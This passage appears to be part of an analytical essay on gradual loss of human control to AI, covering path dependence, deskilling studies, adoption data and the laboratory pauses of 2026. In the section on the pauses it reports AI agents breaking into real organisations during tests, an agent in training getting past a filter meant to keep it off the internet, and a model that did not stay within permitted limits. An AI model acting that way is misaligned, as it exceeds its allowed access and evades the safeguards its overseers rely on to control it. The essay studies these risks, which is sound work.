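People disagree about the danger, which partly explains why some refuse to make sacrifices to prevent it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gives a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. Others think the chance is negligible, and a government has no obvious way to tell who is right. It isn't irrational for someone who is unconvinced to refuse.

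The people who would pay for protection also wouldn't receive most of the benefit. Suppose a company can keep a small team able to do a job without AI for $1 million a year. Without the team, it expects a 1 per cent chance each year of a failure that would cost it $40 million. The team saves the company an average of $400,000 a year, which is less than it costs, so the company lets it go. If the same failure would also cost customers and other firms $100 million, the team is worth $1.4 million a year in total, more than it costs. The customers could in theory pool their money to keep the team, as Liebowitz and Margolis would point out, but they would first have to know that the company had let it go.

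Regulators can sometimes preserve a fallback, meaning the skills, people and equipment to do a job without the technology. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, after its analysis of flight data found an increase in manual flying errors. This was inexpensive, and it was unusually easy in aviation because a single regulator oversees the airlines and crashes are obvious. Office work has no single regulator, and its failures are easier to miss.

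Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for dealing with the larger danger. If they are right, the outcome isn't remediable in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense, since there is no feasible alternative to compare it with, and the theory barely applies to it. But cheap local remedies do exist, so a ministry or hospital that lets its last trained staff leave in 2027, knowing the risk, would be a plausible candidate for the third-degree case that Liebowitz and Margolis could not find in 1995.

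### Whether every path leads to reliance

The other difficulty is that competition alone may explain why societies come to rely on AI. Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually give way to those who don't. They cite the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who argued in 2015 that economic and military competition constrains large-scale outcomes even when everyone is free to make uncompetitive choices for a while. They also quote MacInnes and co-authors, who studied rival states and concluded that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." If so, societies would come to rely on AI regardless of the chance early events that path dependence emphasizes.

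Two hypothetical markets of ten firms each illustrate when AI adoption is path dependent. In the first, using AI adds 2 units to a firm's profit whatever the others do, so all ten firms end up using it, regardless of the order in which they adopt. In the second, adopting AI costs a firm 3 units and brings it 1 unit for each other firm that has adopted, because suppliers and trained staff adjust. A firm therefore profits from adopting only after more than three others have. This market can end up with no firms using AI or with all of them using it, depending on what the first firms do.

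Kulveit and colleagues describe mostly the first kind of market, with elements of the second in their account of culture. Lock-in can still matter in the first kind, because firms that lose their skills will find it expensive to stop using AI if it later disappoints them. But the process they describe isn't path dependent, and Page's urn experiments show that even strong increasing returns can lead to the same result in every history.

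Jedlička's point about differences between countries doesn't fully answer the competition explanation. If Europe limited AI and others didn't, Kulveit and colleagues expect that the most powerful economies would be in the countries where people had the least influence. Competition would then select among the paths that countries had taken. How much this matters depends on how harsh the competition is. Germany closed its nuclear reactors and remains a rich country, and plenty of states live for decades with institutions that are less efficient than their neighbours'. The pressure is much greater in a war, so I expect military uses of AI to fit the competition explanation best.

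Even if societies come to rely on AI, chance and early choices could still shape much of how they do so. Nearly every industrial country built railways, probably because of competition, but chance events early on determined where tracks of different gauges met and how much it cost to remove these breaks. With AI, early choices might strongly affect which decisions people keep, whether the law settles this before or after firms reorganise, and how many organisations still have a fallback.

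### What people have handed over so far

The best evidence about skills comes from studies in which people use AI and then work without it. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse in an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice results even more and largely removed the harm. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one, and were not significantly faster.

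These experiments measured people's failure to acquire skills, but a study of doctors comes closer to measuring the loss of skills they already had. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths that can become cancerous. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found such a growth fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent after. The study did not assign patients at random, so a change in workload or in who came for examination could explain some of the drop. None of the three studies shows how quickly practice would restore the skill, and that matters more for lock-in than the size of the loss.

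Hiring also affects the fallback, because today's beginners will be the experts of the 2040s. An August 2026 update to *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement of workers. This pattern is roughly what the start of anticipatory disinvestment would look like, though employers may have other reasons for hiring fewer young people.

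Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says that Claude "leads" about a quarter of its AI research. The company used its own models to make the second estimate, and people still supervised the work. Nobody outside Anthropic has checked either number, and the share of merged code doesn't measure how much thought people put into requesting and reviewing it. Surveys cover other firms. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey (2026) asked large companies whether they were scaling up AI agents, and the US Census Bureau asks firms of all sizes whether they use AI (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, 2026).

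| What was measured | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's AI research "led" by Claude | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Anthropic |
| Firms with revenue above $1 billion scaling up agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) | McKinsey |
| US firms using AI | 18% | 22% (eight months later) | Census Bureau |

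Delegation is therefore moving quickly in the laboratories and large companies, and slowly elsewhere. McKinsey also found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their profits stayed flat at 37 per cent. If competition were forcing firms to adopt agents, adopters should be earning more than firms that hold back, but most don't yet report that they are. Firms may be adopting agents because they hope for future gains or because their rivals are adopting them. That would resemble the second of the two imaginary markets, where history has more room to matter. But profits often lag behind investment, and a firm that adopts AI just to keep up may see no gain. Another year or two of data would help a lot here.

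### The pauses of 2026

The laboratories also paused training and testing several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests, and the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

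On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, OpenAI was reported to have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits.

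Two companies competing hard for customers each halted some work on their own. No law forced them to, and they gave up time and probably revenue. This is evidence against the view that nobody can stop. Hendrycks and colleagues had argued that a voluntary halt would fail because rivals want the same abilities that would trigger it, though they had states in mind. In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, the people running these laboratories still had effective rights to decide.

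The pauses were short, though, and each followed a visible incident. Sudan's growers also cut back on spraying only after a crisis. In the gradual scenarios, nothing dramatic happens for a long time, and *Policy myopia* predicts that institutions will neglect that kind of process. A company stopping training after a break-in is weak evidence that a ministry would take back its benefit decisions from a system that seems to work well.

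Anthropic also changed its own rules to account for competition. In February it dropped an earlier pledge and would no longer pause for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the pace needed controlling. Someone who thought one company could safely slow down alone would see less need for such coordination.

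The months since October look more like a delay than a change of course. By December OpenAI was steering customers of its retiring models to GPT-6.2 Sol and had agreed to let SpaceX's coding tool offer Astra, the model it had classed as a critical cybersecurity risk. Newer models on sale don't prove that the paused training resumed, since OpenAI may have trained them earlier, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have needed the extra time. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to evaluate and interrupt them. A pause narrows that gap, and so counts as control, only if the company improves its safeguards in the meantime. The incident of 20 September suggests that they hadn't improved enough during the summer's pause.

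Customers lost access to almost nothing during the pauses, and developers kept OpenAI's models in Cursor all autumn, so the pauses provide very little evidence about whether users could take work back. OpenAI's own staff came closest to testing this, because the September pause covered tool use by its most capable models as well as training. How much research they got done while those models were idle would be a better measure of their dependence than the share of code that AI writes.
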